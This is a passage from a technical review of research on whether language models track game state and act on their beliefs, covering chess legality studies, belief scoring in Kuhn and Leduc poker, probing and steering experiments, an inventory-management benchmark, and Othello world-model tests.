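Every prompt included the position, so forgetting earlier moves doesn't fully explain these illegal moves. A model can still misread the notation. In the example with the trapped knight, FEN gives Black's second row as "ppp2ppp", where the 2 stands for the empty squares d7 and e7. A reader who miscounts will put a pawn on the wrong square. A model can also read every square correctly but fail to work out which moves are legal.

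In games with many retries, only about 10% to 20% of the retries came in the first half. Because the software corrected the position at every turn, this pattern need not come from accumulating errors like those in the earlier calculation. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that memorized openings helped the models early on and that later positions were more confusing. A rise in illegal moves during a game is therefore not enough to show that a model is gradually losing track of the game state.

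Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, let models request the board and a list of legal moves before choosing. They then removed the list for two models, both on a low reasoning setting, playing against an opponent that moved at random. With a draw counting as half a win, Grok 3 Mini's score fell from 63% to 37%, and o4-mini's from 95% to 87%. With 30 games in each condition, o4-mini's fall is only two or three games and could easily be chance. Grok 3 Mini's larger fall suggests that it had real difficulty working out legal moves, though the rate of legal moves would measure this more directly than match scores do.

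Giving a model a list of legal moves also changes how it plays. In *ChessArena* (2025), the list almost eliminated illegal moves, but models without special training in reasoning then tended to answer without much analysis, and often chose worse moves than when they had to work out the options themselves. The list can therefore make a model's understanding harder to judge, because there are fewer illegal moves and less reasoning to examine. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), two small models trained on chess made no meaningful progress unless the prompt contained the legal moves.

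The most dramatic figures come from a weak source. *ChessBench* (2026) is a note about the benchmark of the same name, written by Anthropic's model Claude and posted on a York University website in July. It reports that Claude Opus made legal moves 8% of the time without a list of legal moves and 73% of the time with one. It presents this as evidence that the model cannot keep track of the board, but later concedes that the trouble may be in working out legal moves. Even 73% is strange, because always copying the first move on the list would score 100%.

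### What better play establishes

Models trained to reason at length before answering have played chess much better than other models. In the main experiment by Kolasani and colleagues, in which models could request the legal moves, reasoning models won an average of 45% of their games against the random player, and the others won 0.7%. OpenAI's o3 won all 30 of its games at a medium reasoning setting. At a low setting, its estimated rating was 758, compared with an average of 611 for Chess.com users and 2839 for the site's best player.

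Newer models soon passed o3. In *Game Arena*, which used its own rating scale, Gemini 3 Pro was rated 316 points above o3, which corresponds to an expected score of about 86% in games between them. The ChessBench note from July 2026 ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro first with a rating of 1149, still at the level of a casual player, and GPT-5.5 second with 1119. Neither comparison includes the strongest models of late 2026, so the best language models now play at least this well.

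The same note attributes weak chess to a failure to keep track of the board, but its figures do not fit that explanation well. GPT-5.4 was best at avoiding illegal moves but had only the fourth-highest rating. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest rating, was third at avoiding illegal moves. Once a model makes few illegal moves, the quality of its legal ones probably matters more.

When a model is given the current position before each move, plays forty legal moves and wins, it has shown that it can usually read the notation and work out what the rules permit. That is an advance over models that could not finish a game. But it has not shown that it could reconstruct the position from the moves alone, because it never had to. An experimenter could test this by supplying only the moves and asking, at several points in the game, which piece is on every square. Games with unusual or random moves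 would be more informative, because familiar openings would make the early answers easy.

A model that passes that test by writing down the position after every move still counts as tracking the state in the sense used here, as does a person who keeps score on paper. But the result applies only to the model when it writes notes. If a researcher runs the same model in a large simulation and tells it to reply with a single word to save money, it may lose track of the position after three moves.

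## Comparing each action with the state and the model's beliefs

In poker, unlike in chess, a player also needs a belief about the hidden cards, which is an estimate of how likely the opponent is to hold each one. A model can play badly because it forms a poor belief from what it has seen, or because it states or encodes a good belief but does not use it when it moves. Researchers call the second failure the *knowing-doing gap*.

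A game's result cannot show which of these failures occurred, so several studies from 2026 score each decision. The software records the model's action and asks the model, usually in a separate call, what it believes about the hidden facts. A program then computes what a player should believe given the evidence, and which action is best given the model's stated belief.

### One decision in Kuhn poker

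Harold Kuhn's simplified poker, from 1950, is small enough to work through by hand. The deck contains only a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card. The first player can check or bet one chip. After a bet, the other player can fold and give up the pot, or call by adding one chip, in which case the higher card wins. If the first player checks, the second can bet one chip, and the first must then fold or call. If both players check, the higher card wins.

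Suppose you hold the queen and check, and your opponent bets. The pot now contains three chips, and calling costs one. If you call, you win the three chips if your opponent has the jack and lose your one chip if your opponent has the king. If *p* is the probability that your opponent has the jack, calling earns an average of 3*p* − (1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 1, chips more than folding. Calling is therefore better than folding only if *p* is above one quarter.

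Before the bet, the jack and the king were equally likely. In equilibrium, a player in your opponent's position always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack one time in three. In six such hands, three with each card, that player would bet three times with the king and once with the jack. The probability of a jack after a bet is therefore one quarter, so calling and folding earn the same.

Here is how four players would score if each stated a belief and then acted:

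| Stated chance of a jack | Action | Error in the belief | Is the action best, given that belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Call | 25 points too high | Yes |
| 50% | Fold | 25 points too high | No, calling would earn 1 chip more |
| 30% | Fold | 5 points too high | No, calling would earn 0.2 chips more |
| 10% | Fold | 15 points too low | Yes |

Against an opponent who plays the equilibrium, all four would earn the same on average from this decision. An observer who saw only the moves would have no reason to criticize any of them.

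### Play that ignores the cards

*Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) scored nearly 1.2 million decisions in this way. The decisions came from three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Mistral-Nemo. The models played Kuhn poker, Leduc poker (which adds a shared card and a second round of betting), a bidding game called Goofspiel, Liar's Dice, and Dark Hex, a board game in which players cannot see each other's stones. Each model faced four programs: one that always bet, one trained by playing itself, one that followed a near-equilibrium strategy, and one designed to compute best replies. In Goofspiel and Dark Hex, the last program only followed a fixed fallback policy. The near-equilibrium strategy was also the reference for scoring.

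An action can fit a model's belief by accident if the model takes the same action whatever the situation, so Kingston and colleagues first checked whether the actions changed with the state. They grouped decisions in which a model had the same seat and legal actions. If the model chose the same action throughout a group, even though the prompts described different situations, they counted those decisions as *state-blind*. The state-blind share is the proportion of decisions counted this way.

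Playing the same action every time is sometimes correct, for example against an opponent who always defects in the prisoner's dilemma. In Dark Hex, the reference strategy's preferred action was also constant wherever the check could run. Excluding cases where the reference did not vary or the model encountered too little variety to judge left 38 of the 60 combinations of model, game and opponent. The model's action never varied with the state in 10 of these, varied in some groups in 20, and varied in every group in 8.

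OLMo was completely state-blind in Kuhn poker, meaning that in a given seat with given options, it did the same thing whichever card it held. Yet 83% of its actions were within 0.01 points of the best available value according to the reference strategy, compared with 78% for Qwen, whose actions did change with the state. Mistral was completely state-blind in Leduc poker and chose near-best actions 88% of the time, the same as Qwen. Close to equilibrium, many actions earn nearly the same, as calling and folding do with the queen, so a player that ignores its cards can still seem to play well.

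These results come from runs at temperature 0, where a model always gives its most likely reply. Suppose a model would bet with probability 0.9 when it holds the king and 0.6 when it holds the jack. At temperature 0 it would bet every time, so its actions would not show that the card affects its betting. When Kingston and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.2, the number of completely state-blind combinations fell from 16 of the 46 they could assess to 5 of 50. Both counts include games where the reference was constant. OLMo's share in Kuhn poker fell from 1 to 0.

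That drop does not show that OLMo was using its cards, because a player who moved at random would also have a share of about 0. One stray action removes a whole group from the state-blind count. A low share is therefore weak evidence that play uses the state sensibly, although a high share is good evidence that play ignores the state under the tested conditions.

The results also depend on the prompt. With an earlier version, Mistral was completely state-blind in Kuhn poker and OLMo's state-blind share was at most 0.37. With the later version, OLMo was the more state-blind of the two. Adding a summary or transcript of earlier hands reduced constant play in 9 of the 13 pairs of model and game where a reduction was possible. Kingston and colleagues did not test a prompt lengthened with irrelevant text, so the extra length, rather than the information in the history, may have caused the reduction.

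### When to withhold a score

In the queen example, a player that always states that a jack is 50% likely and always calls would get a perfect score for consistency without having read anything, because every call is a best response to its stated belief. Kingston and colleagues avoid treating such scores as evidence by using an *admissibility gate*, a rule that withholds a belief score, and gives a reason, when the run cannot support it.

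The gate withholds some scores because there are fewer than 30 usable decisions, because the program cannot match the stated belief to the hidden facts, or because the model never met two different situations in the same seat. The last problem occurs in games without dealt cards or dice when the opponent always plays the same way, since a model at temperature 0 then repeats the same game. The gate also withholds a score if the model gave one action and one belief throughout, even though it met different situations and the correct belief changed. Unlike the other failures, which come from limits of the experiment, this one is a finding about the model. The gate let through 123 of 180 belief scores and withheld the other 57, all in Goofspiel and Dark Hex.

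The gate is fairly lenient, because a score passes if either the action or the belief varies. OLMo's scores in Kuhn poker passed even though its action never changed. Readers still need to consider those scores alongside the state-blind share.

The distance between two beliefs is how much probability would have to move to turn one into the other. In the queen example, an answer of 50% is 0.25 away from the correct answer of 25%. The scores that passed, averaged over games and opponents at temperature 0, were as follows.

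| | Qwen | Mistral | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability placed on a best response to the stated belief | 0.528 | 0.431 | 0.390 |
| The same for a player who acts at random | 0.376 | 0.375 | 0.361 |
| Distance of the stated belief from the correct one | 0.250 | 0.288 | 0.283 |
| Distance if the player always says that all options are equally likely | 0.353 | 0.342 | 0.349 |
| Distance if the player keeps its first correct belief and never updates it | 0.175 | 0.167 | 0.180 |

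The random player's score matters here because it differs so much between games. A random action is a best response half the time in Kuhn poker but only 12% of the time in Liar's Dice, where there can be a dozen legal bids. Qwen's 44% in Liar's Dice is therefore more impressive than its 63% in Kuhn poker. When Kingston and colleagues counted only the combinations where less than half of the play was state-blind, Qwen's actions beat chance by 0.19 and Mistral's by 0.17, while OLMo's were 0.04 below chance. Mistral and OLMo had only four such combinations each.

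The stated beliefs were also inaccurate. A player who worked out the odds at its first decision and then ignored everything the opponent did would have been closer to the correct belief than any of the models. The averages understate the models' errors because they include first decisions, where the correct belief is often just the odds of the deal. After the opponent had acted, the models' average distance from the correct belief rose to between 0.42 and 0.43.

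### Reading beliefs from a model's internal activity

A model may have better information than its answers suggest. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for this information with *probes*, small predictors trained to read a quantity from the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on repeated games with two actions, Kuhn poker expanded to three players and twenty cards, and The Chameleon, a party game in which one player tries to hide that they don't know the secret word.

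In the repeated games, the opponent chose between actions A and B with fixed probabilities that the model was not told. Sobotka and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity just before it gave its move. They trained the probe on about 2,600 games to predict the probabilities from this activity, then tested the probe on unseen games. For comparison, they gave the model the same game history and asked it to state the probabilities.

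The probes were more accurate than the models' stated beliefs for four of the five hidden facts. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers could not train a probe of the usual kind and used a cruder method. The researchers conclude that the models form beliefs that they do not report faithfully. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because the probes were trained on thousands of games labeled with the answers, and the models had to answer without such training.

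A probe might also do the inference itself instead of reading a result the model has already computed. Sobotka and colleagues tested this by training the same simple type of predictor directly on the payoffs and moves. It estimated the opponent's probabilities nearly as well as the probe did, since counting past moves is enough for that. But it was no better than chance at finding the game's equilibrium or identifying which of two described types the opponent was. For those two facts, the model's activity contained something that the predictor could not get from the raw record.

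The decoded beliefs became less accurate when an answer required several steps. In the easiest version, the prompt described two types of opponent, for example one that plays A 28% of the time and one that plays A 63% of the time. With the larger models, the probes identified the opponent's type correctly in over 75% of games. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type behaved differently in red and blue rounds. When the prompt gave only the types' payoffs, so that a player had to work out how each would behave, accuracy was sometimes close to chance.

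The models' decoded beliefs also responded less to new evidence as a game went on. With the two types above, seeing the opponent play A should multiply the odds of the second type by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25, in every round. Early in the game, the beliefs changed by about the right amount. By round 10, the changes were too small, and their correlation with the correct changes had fallen to less than half its initial value. The models were therefore not applying the correct calculation consistently.

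### Information that does not reach the move

To test whether a decoded belief affected play, Sobotka and colleagues altered the belief. Using a technique called *steering*, they added the direction found by the probe to the model's internal activity, which pushed the model towards believing, for instance, that the opponent had a higher card. They then checked whether the model's choices moved towards those it made when the belief was true.

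This happened in about 70% of trials in the repeated games, where chance would give 50%. It happened about 50% of the time for gpt-oss in poker, and the results were also at chance in The Chameleon, where the researchers had only the cruder method. The decoded belief therefore had a small influence on moves in the repeated games.

For each repeated game, Sobotka and colleagues calculated what the model would have earned by playing the best response to its own decoded belief. This would have beaten the model's actual play in about 95% of games. That figure includes tiny gains, because actual play was scored using the probabilities that the model gave to its two actions, so a model that chose the better action with probability 0.99 would still fall slightly short. But the shortfall was often large. Llama 3.1 70B got only 34.4% of the way from random choice to perfect play, and acting on its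 decoded belief would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap. The result also held when the researchers used the model's most likely action instead of these probabilities.

This is only partly a failure to act on beliefs. Sobotka and colleagues drew the payoffs at random, and in about half of all such games one action earns more whatever the opponent does. In one of their sample prompts, A earns 4.2 or 4.4 points, depending on the opponent's move, and B earns 9.6 or 7.9. A player can choose correctly in that game from the payoff table alone, without any belief about the opponent. Since acting on the decoded belief would have earned the models more in about 95% of games, they must have earned less than they could have in most of these easy games too.

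Part of the trouble was Llama's preference for the letter A. It often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response, but when B was best, the probability it gave B was much lower and varied widely. An auditor who saw such a model choose A would be wrong to infer from this that it had a view about the opponent.

Good play can also occur without the right belief. In the hardest version of the task with two types of opponent, the type was most difficult to decode, yet Llama chose the best action 94% of the time. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* tested a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on the prisoner's dilemma, stopping it after each sentence of its written reasoning and asking it to identify the opponent's strategy and choose a move. The identification usually settled before the move did. However, the model tended to defect when unsure.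 Against an opponent that moved at random, it identified the strategy only 26% of the time but still gave defecting, the best action, an average probability of 0.87.

The same habit was harmful against tit for tat, an opponent that copies the player's previous move and is therefore worth cooperating with. The model gave the best action a probability of 0.71 before reasoning and 0.35 afterwards. In nearly 95% of the rounds that ended with the wrong identification, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in its reasoning. Someone who tested the model only against the random opponent would have thought it was good at judging other players.

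### From the reasoning to the decision

When a model writes out its reasoning, we can also check whether its stated decision follows from that reasoning and whether its action matches the decision. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) examined these two steps separately in Texas hold'em poker. The models' actions almost always matched their stated decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 stated one decision and played another 0.7% of the time, and DeepSeek-Reasoner did so 1.4% of the time.

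Those rates depend on the model stating its decision on a separate, labelled line. When Wang used a program to guess the decision from phrases such as "should raise" in the reasoning, Haiku appeared to contradict itself 26% of the time. Reasoning often includes several possible actions, and the program frequently picked the wrong one. An experimenter could easily have reported the 26% figure as a large knowing-doing gap.

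Wang examined the step from reasoning to decision by having the models write down their equity (the share of the pot they expected to win), the pot odds (the cost of calling as a share of the pot after the call), a rule, and a decision. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, and copied out the rule. Under that rule it should have raised, but it called, explaining that its hand was too marginal for a raise.

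Decisions of this kind made up 11.3% of Haiku's decisions and 3.1% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's. Of Haiku's wrong decisions that Wang could classify, 33% broke the rule, 38% began with a bad estimate of equity, and 29% were close calls. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, only 8% broke the rule and 52% began with a bad estimate. When Haiku broke the rule, it chose the more cautious action 99.5% of the time, so it was probably not just failing to compare two numbers. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut these cases by about half.

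Wang treats them as failures to follow the model's own reasoning. But the prompt dictated the wording of the rule, so copying it out does not show that Haiku accepted it. The rule is also crude poker advice, because it requires a raise with any hand slightly better than the pot odds, regardless of how many opponents remain, and a good player might call instead. Haiku disobeyed an instruction, but some of these decisions may reflect a better understanding of poker than the rule does.

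The near-perfect match between decision and action was easy to achieve, because the model wrote both in the same reply and only had to repeat a word. Kingston and colleagues tested a much harder link, since their models had to choose an action that suited a probability they stated in a separate call. The two studies can therefore both be right about the knowing-doing gap, even though the first found almost no gap at the final step and Kingston and colleagues found actions only slightly more consistent with beliefs than chance would produce.

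### A reference player with the same information

Any standard for good play must account for what the player could know. Suppose you hold the queen, and we compare you with a player who can see the opponent's card. That player would call against the jack, win three chips, and fold against the king. Since the opponent has a jack a quarter of the time, that player would earn 0.75 chips more per hand than you could by playing perfectly. Part of your shortfall would come from not seeing the card, and nobody could tell from the score how much came from bad decisions.

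*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) includes a *fair reference player*, which receives the same observations as the model. Both manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden conditions, such as port congestion and rising demand, change over time and can be inferred only from noisy weekly reports. The reference player updates its probabilities for each condition by Bayes' rule, simulates about 200 possible futures, and chooses the cheapest action from a short menu. A second program ignores the reports and restocks to a fixed level.

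The two programs define a scale on which the fixed rule scores 0 and the fair player scores 1. In one episode the fixed rule cost $9,101 and the fair player cost $6,932. Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539, saving $562 of a possible $2,169 relative to the fixed rule, so it scored 0.26. The model also had to explain its order every week, and another language model checked which problems the explanation mentioned.

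| Model | Problems named | Average delay before naming | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 weeks | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 weeks | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 weeks | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 weeks | −0.23 |

All four models noticed most problems within about a week, but two of them still did worse than a rule that made no attempt to detect problems. In one episode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly diagnosed a canal closure that lasted two weeks. It then paid for air freight, fixed its shipping rate for four weeks and ordered 80 more units, though it already had 117 on the way and sold about 20 a week. Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake in another episode. With its shelves empty and the port blocked, it placed no order because 104 units were already in transit, although it had recognized that the blockage was delaying them.

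Deb and Krishnan conclude that the failures are mainly in acting, not in judging the situation. The examples support this, but the percentages are weaker evidence. Their measure of detection doesn't penalize false alarms, so a model that named all six problems every week would score 100%. Naming a problem is also only part of judging it. A manager who knows that the canal is closed but wrongly expects the closure to last two months will order too much because of that mistaken belief.

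Deb and Krishnan disclose that the reference player also has the advantage of knowing the exact probabilities with which each condition starts and ends, while the models got only a description in words. This may explain some of the gap between a model's score and 1. It doesn't explain the negative scores, because the fixed rule used no information about hidden conditions.

A seemingly direct measure of the knowing-doing gap turned out to be misleading. Deb and Krishnan counted how often the shelves ran empty in weeks when the model had correctly named a problem. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest rate, 34%, and Grok 4.5 the lowest, 24%, although Claude's costs were much lower than Grok's. A model may run out less often simply because it spends too much to avoid running out. The shelves also ran empty more often in weeks with a diagnosed problem than in weeks with an undiagnosed one, presumably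 because severe problems are easier to notice.

### Whether the measured belief guided the move

The belief a model states when asked separately may differ from whatever guided its action. Kingston and colleagues acknowledge this, and their prompts make it a serious possibility. When they asked about beliefs, they told the model to assume an opponent who could not be exploited, but when they asked for an action, they did not describe the opponent. A model holding the queen could say that the opponent is 20% likely to have a jack under that assumption, then call because it expects the real opponent to bluff more. The scoring program would mark these answers as inconsistent, even though both are reasonable.

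Using the same description of the opponent in both prompts would remove that particular problem. Another approach is to state the belief in the prompt when the model chooses. When Sobotka and colleagues did this with decoded beliefs, the models' choices changed considerably, but their payoffs did not consistently improve. So the models sometimes failed to make good use of a belief even when it was in the prompt.

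A different problem with decoded beliefs is that the model may never use the information a probe finds in its activity. Probes of models trained on Othello raise the same concern. Similarly, a shop's receipts contain enough information to work out its best-selling item, even if nobody has ever done so. Sobotka and colleagues reply that unused information is what they mean by a gap between belief and action. Their payoff comparison supports this reply because it requires only that the information was present and that acting on it would have earned more, not that the model used it.

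That is a fair defence of the finding, but it gives "belief" a weaker meaning than usual. Comprehension, as defined here, requires information to guide action, so a successful probe is evidence for at most part of it, as is a correct definition of a Nash equilibrium. Steering comes closer to testing the whole, because researchers change the information and check whether the move changes. A weak steering effect is hard to interpret. The model may make little use of the belief, or the probe may have found only one part of a more complicated representation that the model does use.

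Many of these results come from small models, and larger ones do better. Sobotka and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before they answered, stated more accurate beliefs and mostly lost the preference for one letter. The researchers ran the payoff comparison on GPT-5.4 mini, which did not reason in writing. Acting on its own stated beliefs would have earned it more in only 8.5% of games with two actions, so the gap had nearly closed. In games with a third action, the figure rose to 28.1%.

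## Models trained only on records of play

A general-purpose language model is trained on text about chess and poker before it plays them, so an experimenter can't easily tell whether a good move came from the rules or from something people wrote about the game. To avoid this, some researchers train small models from scratch on lists of moves alone, with no rulebooks, pictures of boards or English text. If one of these models follows the rules in a game outside its training data, it must have learned those rules, or something that works like them, from the recorded moves. The researchers also know exactly what the training data contained, and a simple program can give them the true position after every move.

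Most of this work uses Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. When neither player can move, the one with more discs wins. The record of a game is a list of up to 60 squares, without the colours. A disc can change colour several times, so anyone working out the legal moves from the record must first work out the current colour of every disc.

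### Evidence for an internal board

The earliest of these studies, *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021), wrote each move as a starting square and a destination, so that f1b5 moves the piece on f1 to b5. The researchers could then test the model's grasp of a position in the only notation it had, by giving it a game record followed by a starting square and seeing which destination it chose. Suppose the record leaves a white bishop on f1 and a white pawn on g2, and the prompt ends with f1. A model that answers g1 has probably not tracked which piece is on f1, because bishops move only diagonally. If it answers g2, it may have missed the pawn blocking that square.

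After training on 200,000 games, the model chose a legal destination 97.7% of the time for the piece that moved next in the real game, and 91.9% of the time for other movable pieces. With 15,000 training games, the figures were 74% and 65.5%. The test positions came from 51 to 100 moves into games that the model had not seen. In another version, the researchers added the piece's letter to 15% of the training moves, so that they could later prompt with "N" and check whether the model named a square holding a knight. It named a square with a movable piece of the right type at least 99.6% of the time. The model was less accurate at identifying all the legal destinations for a piece. The researchers checked as many of its most likely answers as there were legal destinations (five answers for five destinations, for example), and on average about 85% of those answers were legal.

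In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked for a representation of the board inside a model. They trained one model on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves, and another on about 140,000 championship games. On new games, the first model's preferred move was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained model. To check for memorization, they chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained again. The new model's error rate was still 0.02% on games it could not have memorized.

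They then trained probes to read the colour of each square from the model's internal activity. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares for the model trained on random games and 9.4% for the model trained on championship games. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe misclassified 25% of squares or more. The untrained network also receives the moves, so this comparison suggests that the probe was not simply working out the board from the moves by itself.

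But a probe can't show that the model uses the board when it chooses a move, as with probes for beliefs about opponents. To test this, Li and colleagues adjusted the model's internal activity until the probe read a different board, without changing the record of moves, and watched which moves the model predicted. For example, if a row has a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order, Black may play on the empty square because that traps the white disc. If the adjustment makes the probe read the white disc as black, there is nothing to trap in that row. A model that uses this representation to choose moves should then stop predicting the move, unless another line makes it legal.

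Li and colleagues altered the model's internal representation of the board in 2,000 positions, changing one square each time. They then counted the moves that the model wrongly included or left out, judged by the altered board. In ordinary positions, the model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with about 2.7 if the intervention had done nothing. In positions that no legal game could reach, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. The model could not have copied its moves in those positions from any game record. The researchers had to make the change in several successive layers of the network, because later layers partly restored the original disc from the unaltered record.

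The intervention is better evidence than the probe alone, because altering information that the model doesn't use would not have changed its moves. The intervention may also have disturbed something else that affects the moves, but a stray disturbance would be unlikely to produce almost exactly the set of legal moves for a board that the researchers had made up.

Li and colleagues found no linear representation of the board, meaning one that a probe could read just by weighting and adding the model's internal numbers. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found one by using probes that classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Error rates fell below 10%. A linear probe can do very little calculation of its own, so its success makes it more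 likely that the model had already computed the state of the board. The earlier failure also suggests that a probe may miss information simply because the model stores it in other terms.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven kinds of language model. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. The researchers also used a simple transformation to line up one model's internal features with another's. The aligned features were often more than 80% similar, and the similarity reached 97%. Yuan and Søgaard take this as stronger evidence than probes provide that the models learn the Othello board.

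The comparison doesn't support that much. Yuan and Søgaard compared models trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, those models chose illegal moves between 27% and 38% of the time, so they had not learned the rules well, whatever features they shared. They may have resembled each other because they all tracked something easier, such as how many moves had passed or which squares were full. In a harder and more informative test from the same study, the fully trained models had to produce two moves in succession. Their error rate rose from under 0.1% to between 2.8% and 6.2%, much more than the roughly 0.2% that two independent 0.1% chances of error would produce.

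### Why legal moves can hide a missing board

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that a model can choose legal moves almost all the time without knowing anything about the position. Their example is a variant of Connect 4 in which players keep dropping discs into columns until the grid is full. A small version has two columns, A and B, with room for three discs each. The only rule is that nobody may add to a full column, so the state is the number of discs in each column.

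| Moves so far | Discs in A and B | Can A come next? | Can B come next? | Can A come twice in a row? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 and 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B, A | 1 and 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A, A | 2 and 0 | Yes | Yes | No |

The histories "A, B" and "B, A" lead to the same state, so they must allow exactly the same continuations. A model fails the *same-state test* if it allows "A, A" after one and forbids it after the other. The history "A, A" leads to a different state, but both columns still have room in either state, so the same next moves are legal and the difference only shows over two moves. A model passes the *different-state test* if it allows the continuation "A, A" after "A, B" and forbids it after "A, A".

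A program that picks columns at random passes every same-state test, because it treats all histories alike, and fails every different-state test. In a grid with seven columns and a thousand rows, it would still make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. A program that treated every history as unique could instead fail same-state tests by giving different answers for the same position, so a model has to pass both tests.

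Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to the two Othello models that Li and colleagues had trained. They counted a move as allowed if the model gave it a probability above 1%. For the same-state test, they found two games that reached the same board and generated 30 continuations of one. The model passed only if it allowed all 30 after the other game. For the test on different boards, they looked at continuations that are legal from one board but not the other. They measured how many of these the model found, and how many of the ones it identified were correct.

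| Training games | Same board treated alike | Real differences found | Claimed differences that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Random legal games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The model trained on random games did almost perfectly on the same-state test. The other model failed it essentially every time, although its preferred moves were usually legal and a probe could recover most of the board position from its activations.

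The test that produced the score of zero is stricter than it looks. Strong players avoid bad moves, so a model that predicts their play should give a legal but foolish move a very low probability. If that probability is 1.1% after one game and 0.9% after another, the model fails, even though the two figures differ only slightly.

### Forced detours

A second experiment by Vafa and colleagues avoids this problem because it doesn't use the 1% threshold to judge the models' moves. They let each model play out a game, but sometimes replaced its move with a random legal one, which they call a detour. The model then had to continue from a position it would not have chosen. This is the share of games that contained no illegal moves:

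| Chance of a detour at each move | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on championship games | 100% | 66% | 5% | 1% |
| Model trained on random games | 100% | 99% | 97% | 99% |

If each of a game's 60 moves has a 1% chance of being a detour, about 55% of games will have none. So the championship model must have gone wrong in most of the games with at least one detour. A person who had learned the rules by watching tournaments might play badly after a strange move, but would still know where discs can go. The championship model seems to have learned which moves follow which in good play, and enough about the board to make legal moves in familiar positions.

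The researchers found the same fragility in models trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. A model trained on shortest routes found the shortest path 97% of the time, but with a 10% chance of a detour at each turn, only 8% of its routes were valid. A model trained on random walks through the streets completed 97% of its routes even with a 50% chance of detours, yet it passed the same-state test only half the time. A model that fails that test will therefore not necessarily break down when something unexpected happens.

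### Using the board for a new task

A player who understands an Othello position can use it to choose a move, but also to work out which colour has more discs. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can similarly use the board position for new tasks.

The researchers gave each Othello position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained the models a little further on a small sample of games with these labels. They then looked at which games a model grouped together, not at whether its answers were right, because a small sample can't determine the labels of other positions. If the model used the board, two games that reached the same position should get the same answer, and games that reached different positions should often get different answers across many sets of labels. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than an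 uninformative model.

| Type of network | Same board treated alike: untrained | After Othello training | Different boards told apart: untrained | After Othello training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Training on 20 million games made four of the five networks more consistent about the same board, but all five became worse at telling different boards apart. The transformer, the type of network used in ChatGPT and the Othello models described above, did not improve on either measure.

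The researchers suspected that the models were grouping boards by their legal next moves. They trained a model to output the whole board and found that its boards often had some discs wrong but still gave exactly the right set of legal moves. For example, a row might contain a black disc, two white discs and an empty square, in that order. Black may play on the empty square and trap both white discs. A model that mistakes the first white disc for a black one will still count the move as legal, because one white disc remains to be trapped. The error could matter later, when the legality of a move along another line depends on the colour of that disc.

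Vafa and colleagues describe the models as recovering "enough of" the board to find the legal moves. Further tests supported the idea, since the models were more likely to confuse two boards if both allowed the same next moves.

Someone who believes that a model has an internal board could object that arbitrary labels wouldn't lead the model to use it. Learning from a few examples which features to rely on is also a separate skill from having those features. But the researchers also tried tasks more naturally connected to the board, such as saying which colour has more discs overall or along the edges, and models that scored better on the label test generally learned these tasks better too. So the label test measures something useful. It doesn't contradict the finding by Li and colleagues that a representation of the board affects the next move, because a model may use such a representation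 for one task and not for another.

### An opponent that looks for mistakes

Random detours may miss the positions where a model's grasp of the rules is weakest. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) built an opponent that searches for such positions. They trained 24 chess models with 86 million parameters each, using six sets of games and four training methods. Three sets contained random legal games, and the others contained games by strong players, ordinary online players or chess programs.

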